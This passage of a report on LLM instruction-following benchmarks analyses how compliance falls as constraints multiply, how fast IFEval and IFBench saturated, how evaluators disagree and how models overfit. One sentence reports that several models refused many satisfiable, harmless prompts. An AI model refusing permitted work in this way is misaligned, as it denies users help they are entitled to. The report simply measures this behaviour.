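| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Having more rules to break can't by itself explain a fall this steep. With ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote perfect essays 93.8% of the time, which would mean it followed each rule 99.4% of the time if failures were independent. At that rate, it would have written perfect essays 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 23.8% and zero, so the model must have become less reliable on each rule as the list grew.

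Some of this may come from the task itself. A short essay can fit only so many required words, and each extra one makes it harder to stay within the word limit. The rules Eliav added were easier, on average, than the five fixed ones, which should have raised the average success rate rather than lowered it.

Kutomanov tried to remove such complications by using only one kind of rule. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules could not compete for space or spoil a sentence. Reliability still fell as the number of rules grew. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 at the highest density of replacements. Even at 95% accuracy, if 37 rules each applied once and failures were independent, only 15% of the texts would be perfect.

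### Does it matter how the constraints are presented?

Eliav found no layout that worked best. Whether the rules appeared as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, compliance had collapsed by 80 rules. Placing them in the user's message instead of the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Format had a large effect only on Gemini 3.5 Flash. From 40 rules up, its compliance dropped sharply when the rules were written as prose or a table, and many of its responses contained a fragment of rule-checking instead of the essay.

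The effect of constraint order is less certain. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models broke later instructions more often than earlier ones, especially when the list had 150 to 200 instructions. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no relation between position and success, but those prompts had at most 12 constraints.

Repeating the constraints seems more useful. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which users add formatting requirements over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by an average of 22 points. A model may be able to follow a constraint and still lose track of it. Fu and colleagues found the same when they repeated a constraint after a long chain of thought.

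### Do failures really multiply?

Vasileva reports that constraint-level accuracy, averaged over the 15 models, follows a simple formula:

accuracy with *k* constraints = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

Each added constraint reduces the models' accuracy to about 92% of its previous level. A formula for this decline, fitted to prompts with one to eight constraints, predicted accuracy on prompts with nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. It gives an accuracy of about 41% for eight constraints and 29% for 12.

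Individual models differ widely. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which a model passed fewer than half of the prompts.

| Model | Constraint-level, 1 constraint (%) | 4 constraints (%) | 8 constraints (%) | 12 constraints (%) | Prompt-level below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
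| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1 | 64.6 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 36.3 | 2 |

The two Llama models perform almost equally despite their large difference in size. Many of these constraints are much harder than the word rules in Eliav's test, where all five models passed more than half of the prompts with ten rules. GPT-5.5's limit of six constraints is therefore not a general limit on language models.

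Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so prompt-level accuracy is roughly the product of the constraint-level rates. The pooled figures seem to contradict this. With eight constraints, the average constraint-level rate was 40.7%. If failures were independent, about 0.08% of prompts (0.407⁸) would pass, but 5.7% did, more than 70 times as many.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. If one model met 80% of constraints and another met none, their average would be 40%, but the first would pass 17% of prompts with eight constraints. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, which is closer to 5.7% but still well below it.

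A model is far more likely to satisfy every constraint in a prompt with eight easy ones than in a prompt with several hard ones, and the easy prompts account for many of the passes.

Constraints also tend slightly to fail together. Across 601 pairs of constraints, Vasileva found an average correlation between failures of 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two constraints always fail together. The correlation is highest, around 0.5, for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

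Even a correlation of 0.067 between constraints matters when eight apply at once, because they form 28 pairs. In a simple beta-binomial model where every pair has that correlation and each constraint has a 40.7% chance of being met, all eight are met about 0.5% of the time, roughly six times as often as if they were independent.

The pattern also appears within a single model. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six. If every constraint were equally hard and failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of those prompts, but it did so in at least half. The power formula is therefore a useful guide to how fast scores fall, but it underestimates them when its per-constraint rate is averaged over dissimilar models or prompts.

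A more important limit is that the correlations compare constraints within the same prompt, so they can't show whether combining constraints made each one harder. The falling constraint-level rates show that something made them harder. Vasileva checked whether prompts with more constraints simply contained harder types, and found that average difficulty was about the same however many constraints a prompt had.

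### Unfinished and untagged answers

Some of the lowest scores in this test reflect missing answer tags. The models were supposed to put their final text between these tags. When they didn't, the program checked the whole response, including any written reasoning, which can make a response fail most of its constraints at once.

This may explain why overall constraint-level accuracy, which is normally well above prompt-level accuracy, was equal to it for DeepSeek V4 Pro (both 22.4%) and only slightly higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro (42.1% against 39.4%). Vasileva attributes this to the tags, which DeepSeek used in 73% of its responses and Gemini in 47%.

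Missing tags can't fully explain DeepSeek's failures, because they affected about 27% of its responses, while almost 78% of its prompts failed. Most models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, which a reasoning model can use up before it finishes. In a later experiment with a larger limit, DeepSeek first passed fewer than half of the prompts at five constraints instead of three. Claude 4.7 Opus, which had 16,384 tokens in the main test, would have ranked tenth instead of second with the standard limit.

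The exact match between DeepSeek's two scores is also partly due to how they are averaged. The constraint-level score pools all the checks, so a prompt with 12 constraints counts 12 times, while the prompt-level score counts every prompt once. DeepSeek did best on prompts with few constraints, which raises its prompt-level score relative to its constraint-level score. The unweighted average of its constraint-level rates for one to 12 constraints is 27.8%, compared with 22.4% when the checks are pooled.

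Refusals also cause many failures. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and GPT-5.5 refused 17%. For these models, the drop in compliance therefore reflects some mixture of ability, willingness and test settings.

### Conflict or load?

A constraint becomes harder to follow when it is combined with others, perhaps because the constraints interfere with each other, or because a model has trouble keeping track of many requirements even when they are compatible.

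In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) argue that conflict between constraints is an important reason compliance falls as more are added. Their IBM benchmark, ScaledIF, attaches up to ten IFEval-style constraints to each of 538 requests. Llama-3.3-70B met 88% of constraints when there were two and 66% when there were ten.

They had already screened out contradictions, such as requiring and forbidding the same word, so they looked for "soft conflicts", pairs that are hard but possible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To find them, they gave the model each pair of constraints from a prompt on its own and recorded how often it broke at least one. A prompt's conflict score is the sum of these rates over all ordered pairs, divided by the number of constraints. The average score rose from 0.24 with two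 constraints to 2.03 with ten, and prompts with higher scores had lower compliance.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. In a prompt with ten constraints, each constraint is paired with nine others, so the score would rise as constraints are added even if no pair got worse. Divided by the number of other constraints, the score is 0.24, 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23 for prompts with two, four, six, eight and ten constraints, so the average pair causes no more trouble in a long prompt than in a short one.

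The score also rises whenever either constraint is hard on its own. If a model had an independent 88% chance of meeting each of two constraints, it would break at least one in 1 − 0.88² = 23% of responses. That is almost exactly the measured rate, so the difficulty of the individual constraints could explain the average score without any conflict. Some pairs must still conflict more than others. Elder and colleagues also accept that the number of constraints may have its own effect, partly because the link between conflict and compliance weakens in longer prompts.

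Constraints combined at random often conflict. Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of random sets of four constraints as incompatible and about 98% of random sets of 12. The remaining sets contain no known contradictions, but for many of them, probably few responses satisfy every constraint. People who write prompts don't choose their requirements at random, so their constraints may conflict less often.

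### Frontier models and small models under load

Adding constraints to different parts of the text is a cleaner way to measure load. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) does this with 784 document-writing tasks. Most tasks supply an outline and attach constraints to individual sections, for example that one section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The tasks come in four levels of density, with up to 80 constraints in a document. In tasks without an outline, the constraints apply to the whole document.

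Programs check constraints on language, keywords, emoji and letter case, and an LLM judge checks content, tables, lists and code. The scores are averages over constraints, not prompt-level accuracy. They are probably too high, because the judge passed 45 of the 78 answers that human graders had marked as failures.

The table covers seven of the 17 models. The third column of figures shows how a section's score changes with each step up in density when the number of constraints on that section stays the same.

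| Model | Short documents, fewest constraints | Short documents, most constraints | Change per step from constraints elsewhere (points) | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.4 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | −1.5 | 0.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −1.7 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 | −3.5 | 0.57 |
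| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.58 | −4.7 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | −5.5 | 0.71 |

Constraints on other sections can hardly conflict with those on this one, so the third column comes close to measuring the effect of load alone. Load clearly lowers small models' scores. From the lowest density to the highest, GPT-5 nano loses about 16 points, even though the number of instructions for the section itself does not increase. The strongest models lose 1 to 5 points.

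DeepSeek V4 Pro is among the best models here, which is further evidence that its poor result in Vasileva's test came largely from the token limit and the tags.

The frontier models have more trouble when constraints cover the whole document. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 on the outlined tasks but 0.71 on tasks with whole-document constraints, where it does no better than GPT-5 nano. The gap remains for almost every model when Goldstein and colleagues compare only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, so the number of constraints does not explain it. A rule that covers a whole document can be broken in more places than one that covers a single paragraph.

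Goldstein and colleagues did not check whether the constraints in a task contradict each other, so contradictions could also contribute. But GPT-5.5 does well on the constraints within a section, which they did not check either. Whatever the cause, the usual benchmarks apply every constraint to the whole response, which is where frontier models are weakest.

Models with similar averages can also fail on different constraints. All the frontier models do well on document structure, emoji counts and content, but their scores vary more on lists, tables, code and letter case. Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on code snippets, while the other frontier models in that comparison scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

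### Can a second attempt help?

Trying again should help when a model passes a prompt only some of the time. If it passes 30% of the time, it would pass at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, because 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt passed. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if the attempts were independent. The five responses to a prompt almost always differed, but they tended to fail together. Retrying or asking a model to correct its own answer let it handle one or two more constraints. Telling it to plan before writing made no consistent difference.

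Elder and colleagues had models rewrite a draft five times and used an LLM judge to pick the best version. With ten constraints, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's constraint-level accuracy from 66% to 70%. When the checking programs picked the version instead, accuracy reached 75%. The judge was right about 73% of the time and often chose the wrong rewrite, so about half of the possible gain was lost.

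## How quickly did the scores saturate?

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its practical ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. IFEval saturated in about two years, and scores rose most in the first 13 months. Scores on IFBench started much lower, but the best passed 80% within about eight months.

### The IFEval record

The table gives prompt-level strict accuracy for models released by each date, although some evaluators ran the test months later. Alibaba does not name its metric for Qwen3.5, but it is probably the same. Developers have scored hundreds of models, so a smaller one may have passed either threshold sooner.

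| Released by | Best score (%) | Smallest model above 80% | Smallest model above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4: 76.9 | None | None |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B: 86.0 | Qwen2.5-14B: 81.0 | None |
| December 2024 | o1: 92.6 | Qwen2.5-14B: 81.0 | Llama 3.3 70B: 90.4 |
| Mid-2025 | o1: 92.6 | Qwen3-4B: 81.9 | Llama 3.3 70B: 90.4 |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B: 95.0 | Qwen3.5-4B: 89.8 | Qwen3.5-9B: 91.5 |
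| November 2026 | Sarvam-105B: 96.5 | Qwen3.5-4B: 89.8 | Qwen3.5-9B: 91.5 |

The leaderboard site LLM Stats ranked Qwen3.5-27B first in June 2026, with a score of 95.0 that matches Qwen's model card. The Sarvam score comes from the Indian developer's model card, as quoted by another leaderboard site, LLM Reference. It is an average of four runs with reasoning on, and it is the highest score whose metric is clearly stated.

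Two evaluators can get scores several points apart for the same model on the same metric. For Microsoft's *EUREKA* report (September 2024), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues ran IFEval three times on each of nine models. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored between 80 and 82%. Llama 3.1 405B was marginally ahead, but its score was about 4 points below the 86.0% that Alibaba measured for it.

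In the same report, the strongest models scored close to 100% on constraints about the response's language and on detectable content, such as adding a postscript. Some models scored near 90% on punctuation, format and how a response starts or ends. Scores on length and keywords were still below 80%. Balachandran and colleagues expected several categories to be nearly solved soon and called for harder tests.

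Some newer models scored higher overall than older ones but did worse in particular categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than the older Claude 3 Opus on four of the nine categories, including punctuation and format, and GPT-4o did worse than an earlier GPT-4 on format. A developer who switched to the newer model could have found that a prompt that used to work no longer did.

### Small models and other metrics

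In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote that leading models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Google reported 80.2 for Gemma 3 1B, which supports this, but Alibaba reported only 54.5 for the same model. Liquid AI reported an average of 63.3 across the four standard metrics, about 17 points below Google's figure.

The threshold has since fallen further on Liquid AI's average, where the company's 1.2B model passes with 86.2. In October 2026, *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reported 96.7 for a 1.7B model. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), published two weeks earlier, reported 96.75 for a 24B mixture-of-experts model. Neither announcement names the metric beside the scores, but the company has used the four-way average before.

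LFM3's average of 96.7 would probably mean a prompt-level strict score of about 96%. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 81.3, a failure rate of 18.7%, and its failure rate on prompt-level strict was 23.1%, about 1.23 times as high. Multiplying LFM3's 3.3% failure rate by the same factor gives 4.1%. If that estimate is roughly right, a model small enough to run on a phone scores as well as the best large ones.

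The highest published score is 98.9, which Google reported for Gemma 4 31B, again without naming the metric. LLM Reference's list, which covered 151 models in November 2026, has a top score of 96.8, so it omits Gemma's. GPT-5 had already scored 95.9 in the test by Dong and colleagues in 2025. If their measure is close to prompt-level strict, the record has barely risen since GPT-5's release in August 2025.

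### IFBench and Multi-IF

When Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in July 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. OpenAI's o3 was the exception, beating even the models the team had trained on constraints, the best of which scored about 54%.

Scores rose almost at once. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini on 7 August 2025, about a month after the benchmark's launch, and the model scores 75.4 in Qwen's later comparison. Qwen3.5-27B came six months after GPT-5 mini and reached only 76.5. Artificial Analysis' independent *IFBench* leaderboard lists higher scores for three other models released in 2026: 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3.

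Small models are catching up here too. Liquid AI's 24B and 1.7B models, released in October 2026, score 74.7 and 73.0. The 1.7B model scores at least 23 points higher than GPT-4.1 did 15 months earlier.

On Multi-IF, the multi-turn, multilingual version of IFEval, the best of the larger Qwen3 models scored 72.9 in spring 2025 with reasoning off. Liquid AI reports 89.1 for LFM3-1.7B, 84.4 for Qwen3.5-9B and 80.3 for Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI's previous-generation 1.2B model scored 61.0. The company also compared four models of 24 to 35 billion parameters. Their Multi-IF scores range only from 81.5 to 84.4, while their IFBench scores range from 47.4 to 74.7. Multi-IF may therefore soon be unable to distinguish models of that size.

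| Benchmark | Launch | Early model above 80% | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | November 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024), tested by Microsoft | 4 months |
| IFBench | July 2025 | Grok 4.20 (March 2026, going by its version number), tested by Artificial Analysis | 8 months |
| Multi-IF | October 2024 | Qwen3.5-4B (early 2026), tested by Liquid AI | About a year and a half |

These times are upper limits, because an untested or unlisted model could have reached the threshold earlier. The Multi-IF figure is the least certain, because a 4B model is unlikely to have been the first to pass 80%, and a large model may have done so many months earlier.

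Scores on IFBench took twice as long to reach 80% as scores on IFEval, but they started much lower. GPT-4 was only 3 points short of 80% when IFEval appeared, while GPT-4.1 was more than 30 points short on IFBench.

### What keeps scores below 100%?

IFEval's ceiling is partly due to errors in the test. Dong and colleagues found 11 faulty prompts, which limit a model that follows every instruction to 98.0% on prompt-level strict accuracy.

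The best models are close to this limit. Sarvam-105B scored 96.5%, which means it failed about 19 prompts. If those include the 11 faulty prompts, only about eight of the failures are due to the model. GPT-4 failed 125 prompts in 2023.

A prompt-level strict score above 98.0% would be suspicious, because the model would have to pass some of the mislabelled prompts by doing something other than what the user asked. That could happen by luck or because the model had seen the test's answers in training.

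Ambiguity and rigid checking lower the score by an amount that is harder to estimate. The 29 prompts that don't mention the need for English may not lower a model's score at all if it answers in English anyway. GPT-4 gained 2.4 points at prompt level under loose scoring, but some of those points may have been undeserved.

Scores can also vary randomly between identical runs. Even with the sampling temperature at zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, Balachandran and colleagues found 14% disagreement across three identical runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of IFEval prompts. On the benchmarks with such disagreement, scores for single categories moved by 1 to 4 points between runs. Results for Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large were almost perfectly repeatable.

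IFBench's ceiling is less clear. People checked that each constraint suits its prompt, which should have removed the worst contradictions. A cluster of similar scores is weak evidence of a ceiling. GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 all scored between 75% and 77%, which looked like a plateau until other models passed 80%.

### When a small lead means nothing

On a fixed set of prompts, two models can be compared by counting only the prompts that one passes and the other fails. If there are *d* of these, a lead is distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level only if it exceeds about

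1.96 × √*d* prompts.

Two models that score about 95% on IFEval each fail about 27 prompts. Suppose they share 17 of those failures, which is plausible because of the 11 faulty prompts. The models then differ on 20 prompts, and one needs a lead of about nine prompts, or 1.6 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If they share only seven failures, they differ on 40 prompts, and the lead has to be about 2.3 points. A 1-point lead near the top of IFEval is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better, and a 2-point lead is good evidence only if the models fail mostly the same prompts. If the two scores come from different evaluators, even a 4-point gap may not reflect a difference between the models, as the two results for Llama 3.1 405B show.

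The scores that Alibaba Cloud published at the launch of Qwen3.5 show what this does to a comparison of leading models.

| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 |

The top five models on IFEval are within 2.2 points of each other, or 12 prompts. Their order is weak evidence of which is better, and Qwen3.5 is fifth on IFEval but first on IFBench. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on both, but it trails GPT-5.2 by about 4 points on IFEval and by 17 on IFBench.

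Small leads on IFBench are also unreliable, because it has only 300 prompts (294 in the version in Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*). At a score of 83%, the 95% interval is more than 4 points either way. The top two models on Artificial Analysis's list are 0.4 points apart, or about one prompt, so that gap can be ignored.

### Why did scores rise so quickly?

Models of about the same size have improved a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen2 7B model scored 54.7, and the Qwen model card for the Qwen3.5 9B model lists 91.5. The score rose 37 points in less than two years with hardly any increase in size, so the gain must come from architecture, data and training.

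Much of the rise in scores probably comes from training aimed at this kind of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many technical reports have a section on instruction following, and that developers usually generate training examples for it. The report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes combining machine-written requests with constraints from IFEval's catalogue.

In their RLVR experiment, about a day of training on the right constraint types raised Tülu 3 8B's score from 68.6 to 89.3 on length constraints and from 79.3 to 95.4 on keywords. Microsoft had found that the strongest models of 2024 scored below 80% in both categories, so the small model overtook models many times its size.

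Targeted training is a less convincing explanation for the early jump on IFBench. GPT-5 mini came out about a month after the benchmark, which left OpenAI little time to train on its 58 constraint types. The company may already have been training on similar constraints, or better reasoning may have helped the model count and plan. The timing is consistent with both. Developers of models released in 2026 had months to prepare, so a high IFBench score is no longer good evidence of how well a model follows unfamiliar constraints.

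Scores were much lower on a test with new prompts, though the comparison is imperfect. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) ran 20 prompts of their own on 256 models in October 2025, and only 43.7% of the responses passed. The pass rate was 66.9% for prompts that mainly tested compliance with constraints and 12.0% for those that required manipulating letters and words.

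This doesn't show that IFEval scores are meaningless. The 256 models included many small and old ones, and some prompts tested computation as much as instruction following, such as one that asked for the first prime number after 10,000. Young and colleagues also limited each response to 10 seconds, which a reasoning model can easily exceed.

### How much is selective reporting?

Hardly anyone checks the scores that developers publish. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed IFEval results for 64 models, all self-reported and none verified. Developers can leave out low scores and choose the most favourable metric for the scores they publish.

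Picking the best of several runs would add less. In the repeated runs by Dong and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B passed about 92% of prompts on average but only 85.6% on all ten attempts, so it passed the other 78 prompts about 45% of the time. If each of those 78 had the same independent chance of passing, the total would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4.4 prompts, or 0.8 points. The model probably fails some of the 78 every time, which would make the true figure smaller. Reporting the best of five runs would add less than 1 point on average. Sarvam's average over four runs avoids this bias.

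The settings an evaluator chooses for a competitor's model can matter far more. Liquid AI tested several rival models for its October announcements, and their developers had published their own scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Developer's own score (%) | Liquid AI's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4.5B | IFEval | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | IFEval | 98.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | IFEval | 89.8 | 92.5 |
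| Qwen3.5-9B | IFEval | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 4 4.5B | IFBench | 44 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | IFBench | 59.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | IFBench | 64.5 | 48.8 |

On IFEval, the Gemma models score more than 6 points lower in Liquid AI's tests than in their developer's own, while the Qwen models score slightly higher. The small Qwen gains would be expected if Liquid AI used its four-way average. On IFBench, the two sources agree on Gemma, but the Qwen models score 16 and 21 points lower in Liquid AI's tests. A difference in reasoning settings or token limits could cause drops that large. LFM3-1.7B leads Qwen3.5-9B on IFBench by 24 points using Liquid AI's scores for both models, but by less than 9 using Qwen's own score for Qwen3.5-9B.

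Selective reporting can therefore change a record score by several points, but it can't explain the whole rise on IFEval. Some of the best scores come from competitors, who have no reason to inflate them. Google measured GPT-4's 76.9 in 2023, and Alibaba measured o1's 92.6 and GPT-5.2's 94.8.

### Who still publishes the score?

Most developers that clearly still reported IFEval in autumn 2026 make open-weight models. LLM Reference's November list has recent scores from the model cards of Liquid AI, Sarvam, LG and iFLYTEK. LG's 750B-parameter K-EXAONE 2.0 scores 92.4, below iFLYTEK's 4B model (93.0) and Liquid AI's 1.7B model (96.7).

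It is harder to tell whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still publish IFEval scores for their leading closed models. Alibaba's table includes scores for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but it does not show whether the developers published their own. Google did report a score for its open-weight Gemma 4. A developer that reports no score may have dropped the test because it is saturated, or may have run it and chosen not to publish the result.

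## Do high scores carry over to new constraints and new wordings?

High IFEval scores carry over well to new wordings of the same prompts, but only partly to new types of constraint. In mid-2025, several models that passed 85 to 91% of IFEval's prompts passed only 35 to 42% of the prompts in IFBench, which uses other constraint types. Part of that gap is due to the new constraints being harder.

IFEval is easy to overfit. Its prompts and checking code have been public since 2023, so they may be in models' training data (contamination). Many developers also train on its constraint types. Either would improve a model's IFEval score more than its general ability to follow constraints.

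### What IFBench tests

Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench to measure compliance with constraints that models had not practised. They asked language model users what constraints they had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept those that a short Python function can check, which left 58 types in seven groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
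| Format | 14 | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |
| Count | 9 | Write every *n*th word in French |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Put a given keyword in the *n*th sentence |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed, without answering it |

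Each custom constraint is a complete request. For the other groups, Pyatkin and colleagues added one or two constraints to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used only requests that WildChat had not released, so models could not have seen them in the public dataset. Human annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense for a summary. The result was 300 prompts.

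There is also a multi-turn version, in which the user makes a request, the assistant answers, and the user then asks it to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint.

### The gap in mid-2025

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes a leaderboard with scores on both benchmarks. The table combines five of its results with scores for three weaker models that Pyatkin and colleagues tested before training them further.

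| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 | 49.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.3 | 35.0 | 51.3 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.6 | 37.3 | 48.3 | 2.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO checkpoint | 81.1 | 25.5 | 55.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 | 1.9 |
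| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 | 45.0 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.4 on IFEval and 52.3 on IFBench. Dong and colleagues found that the model met 21 of the 25 constraint types more than 90% of the time, so the low IFEval score is probably due to a fault in the test run.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores isn't enough to show this, because IFBench's constraints are harder as well as less familiar. IFEval's constraints include adding a title and using no commas, while one of IFBench's requires words to alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. A model that had practised none of these would still do worse on the syllable constraint.

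The gap in log-odds between IFEval and IFBench scores is a rough test for overfitting. If IFBench were harder by the same amount for every model, the gap would be about constant. If high IFEval scores came mainly from training heavily on its constraint types, the gap should widen as IFEval scores rise. The gap ranges only from 1.9 to 2.7, although IFEval scores range from 62 to 95. Most of the stronger models have a somewhat wider gap than the two weakest, which is a mild sign of overfitting, but o3 has the highest IFEval score and one of the narrower gaps. Overfitting is still possible, since the gap would also be constant if every developer had overfitted to the same degree.

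OpenAI released o3 about three months before IFBench came out, so its score of 69.3 shows that a model can do fairly well on these constraints without training on the benchmark. Later models have scored above 80% on Artificial Analysis's list of IFBench results, but their developers could have trained them on the benchmark's constraint types.

### The same constraints as a rewriting task

Results on the multi-turn version also suggest that unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on single-turn prompts, multi-turn prompts or a mix of the two, and tested each model on both kinds.

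| Training prompts | IFEval types, single-turn | IFBench types, single-turn | IFEval types, multi-turn | IFBench types, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mix | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

The model trained on single-turn prompts scored 43 points lower on IFBench's constraint types than on IFEval's when it had to write an answer from scratch. On multi-turn prompts, which gave it an answer to rewrite, the difference was less than 14 points. IFBench's constraints were no more familiar there, so something other than unfamiliarity must explain much of the single-turn gap. Working out an answer while obeying an awkward rule may be difficult. The multi-turn prompts may also be easier because each adds one constraint, while single-turn prompts can have two.

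This pattern doesn't hold for every model. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on single-turn prompts, it scored 55.8 on IFBench's constraint types in the single-turn test and 50.0 in the multi-turn test.

The table also shows that gains from training can depend on the form of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.3 on single-turn IFBench before this training. Training on multi-turn prompts raised the score by only 3.4 points, which is within the noise, while training on the mix raised it by 23.5.

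### New values and new categories

Comparing scores on two benchmarks always mixes the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues separated the two effects better by keeping the test the same and varying the training. They ran three such experiments, all on the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B.

One experiment varied the numbers in the constraints. A model that had learned the rule "at most *N* sentences" should be able to apply it to any *N*. In one set-up, the training and test ranges did not overlap, for example 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. In another, the ranges were the same, and in a third, the training range included the test range and extended beyond it.

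Training on values outside the test's range consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range gave scores that were as good, and often better. So the model learned partly about particular values, but the extra variety may have helped it learn the general rule.

The lower scores may come partly from less useful practice in training, not only from a failure to generalise. Many answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway, so an upper limit set between 20 and 40 is easy to meet by accident, and the model learns nothing from GRPO when every answer passes.

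In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues left one category of IFEval constraints out of the training data. Leaving out letter case or detectable format made little difference. The model still reached 89.65 on IFEval, compared with 81.1 before training. Leaving out length or keywords did the most harm.

Differences in how much the checkpoint had left to learn in each category can explain much of this result, without assuming that some skills transfer between categories and others don't. Before this training, the checkpoint already met 94.2% of the format constraints but did much worse on length and keywords. The experiment shows that practice on other categories can't fully replace practice on length and keywords. It is less informative about format and case, especially since the score covers all of IFEval, which dilutes the effect on any one category.

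The third experiment varied how many of IFEval's 25 constraint types were in the training data. Every run included the 29 new training types, called IFTrain, plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval types. This is the paper's clearest sign of overfitting, because training on IFEval's own constraint types raised the IFEval score without a matching gain on other constraints.

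### IFEval++: ten versions of each prompt

People rarely phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does. To test whether small changes matter, Dong and colleagues released IFEval++ in December 2025. It keeps IFEval's 541 prompts, with the faulty ones repaired, and adds nine altered versions of each, which they call "cousin prompts". A language model writes three of each kind:

- **Rephrasing** changes the wording but not the request. "Write a blog post" might become "Write a blog-style article".
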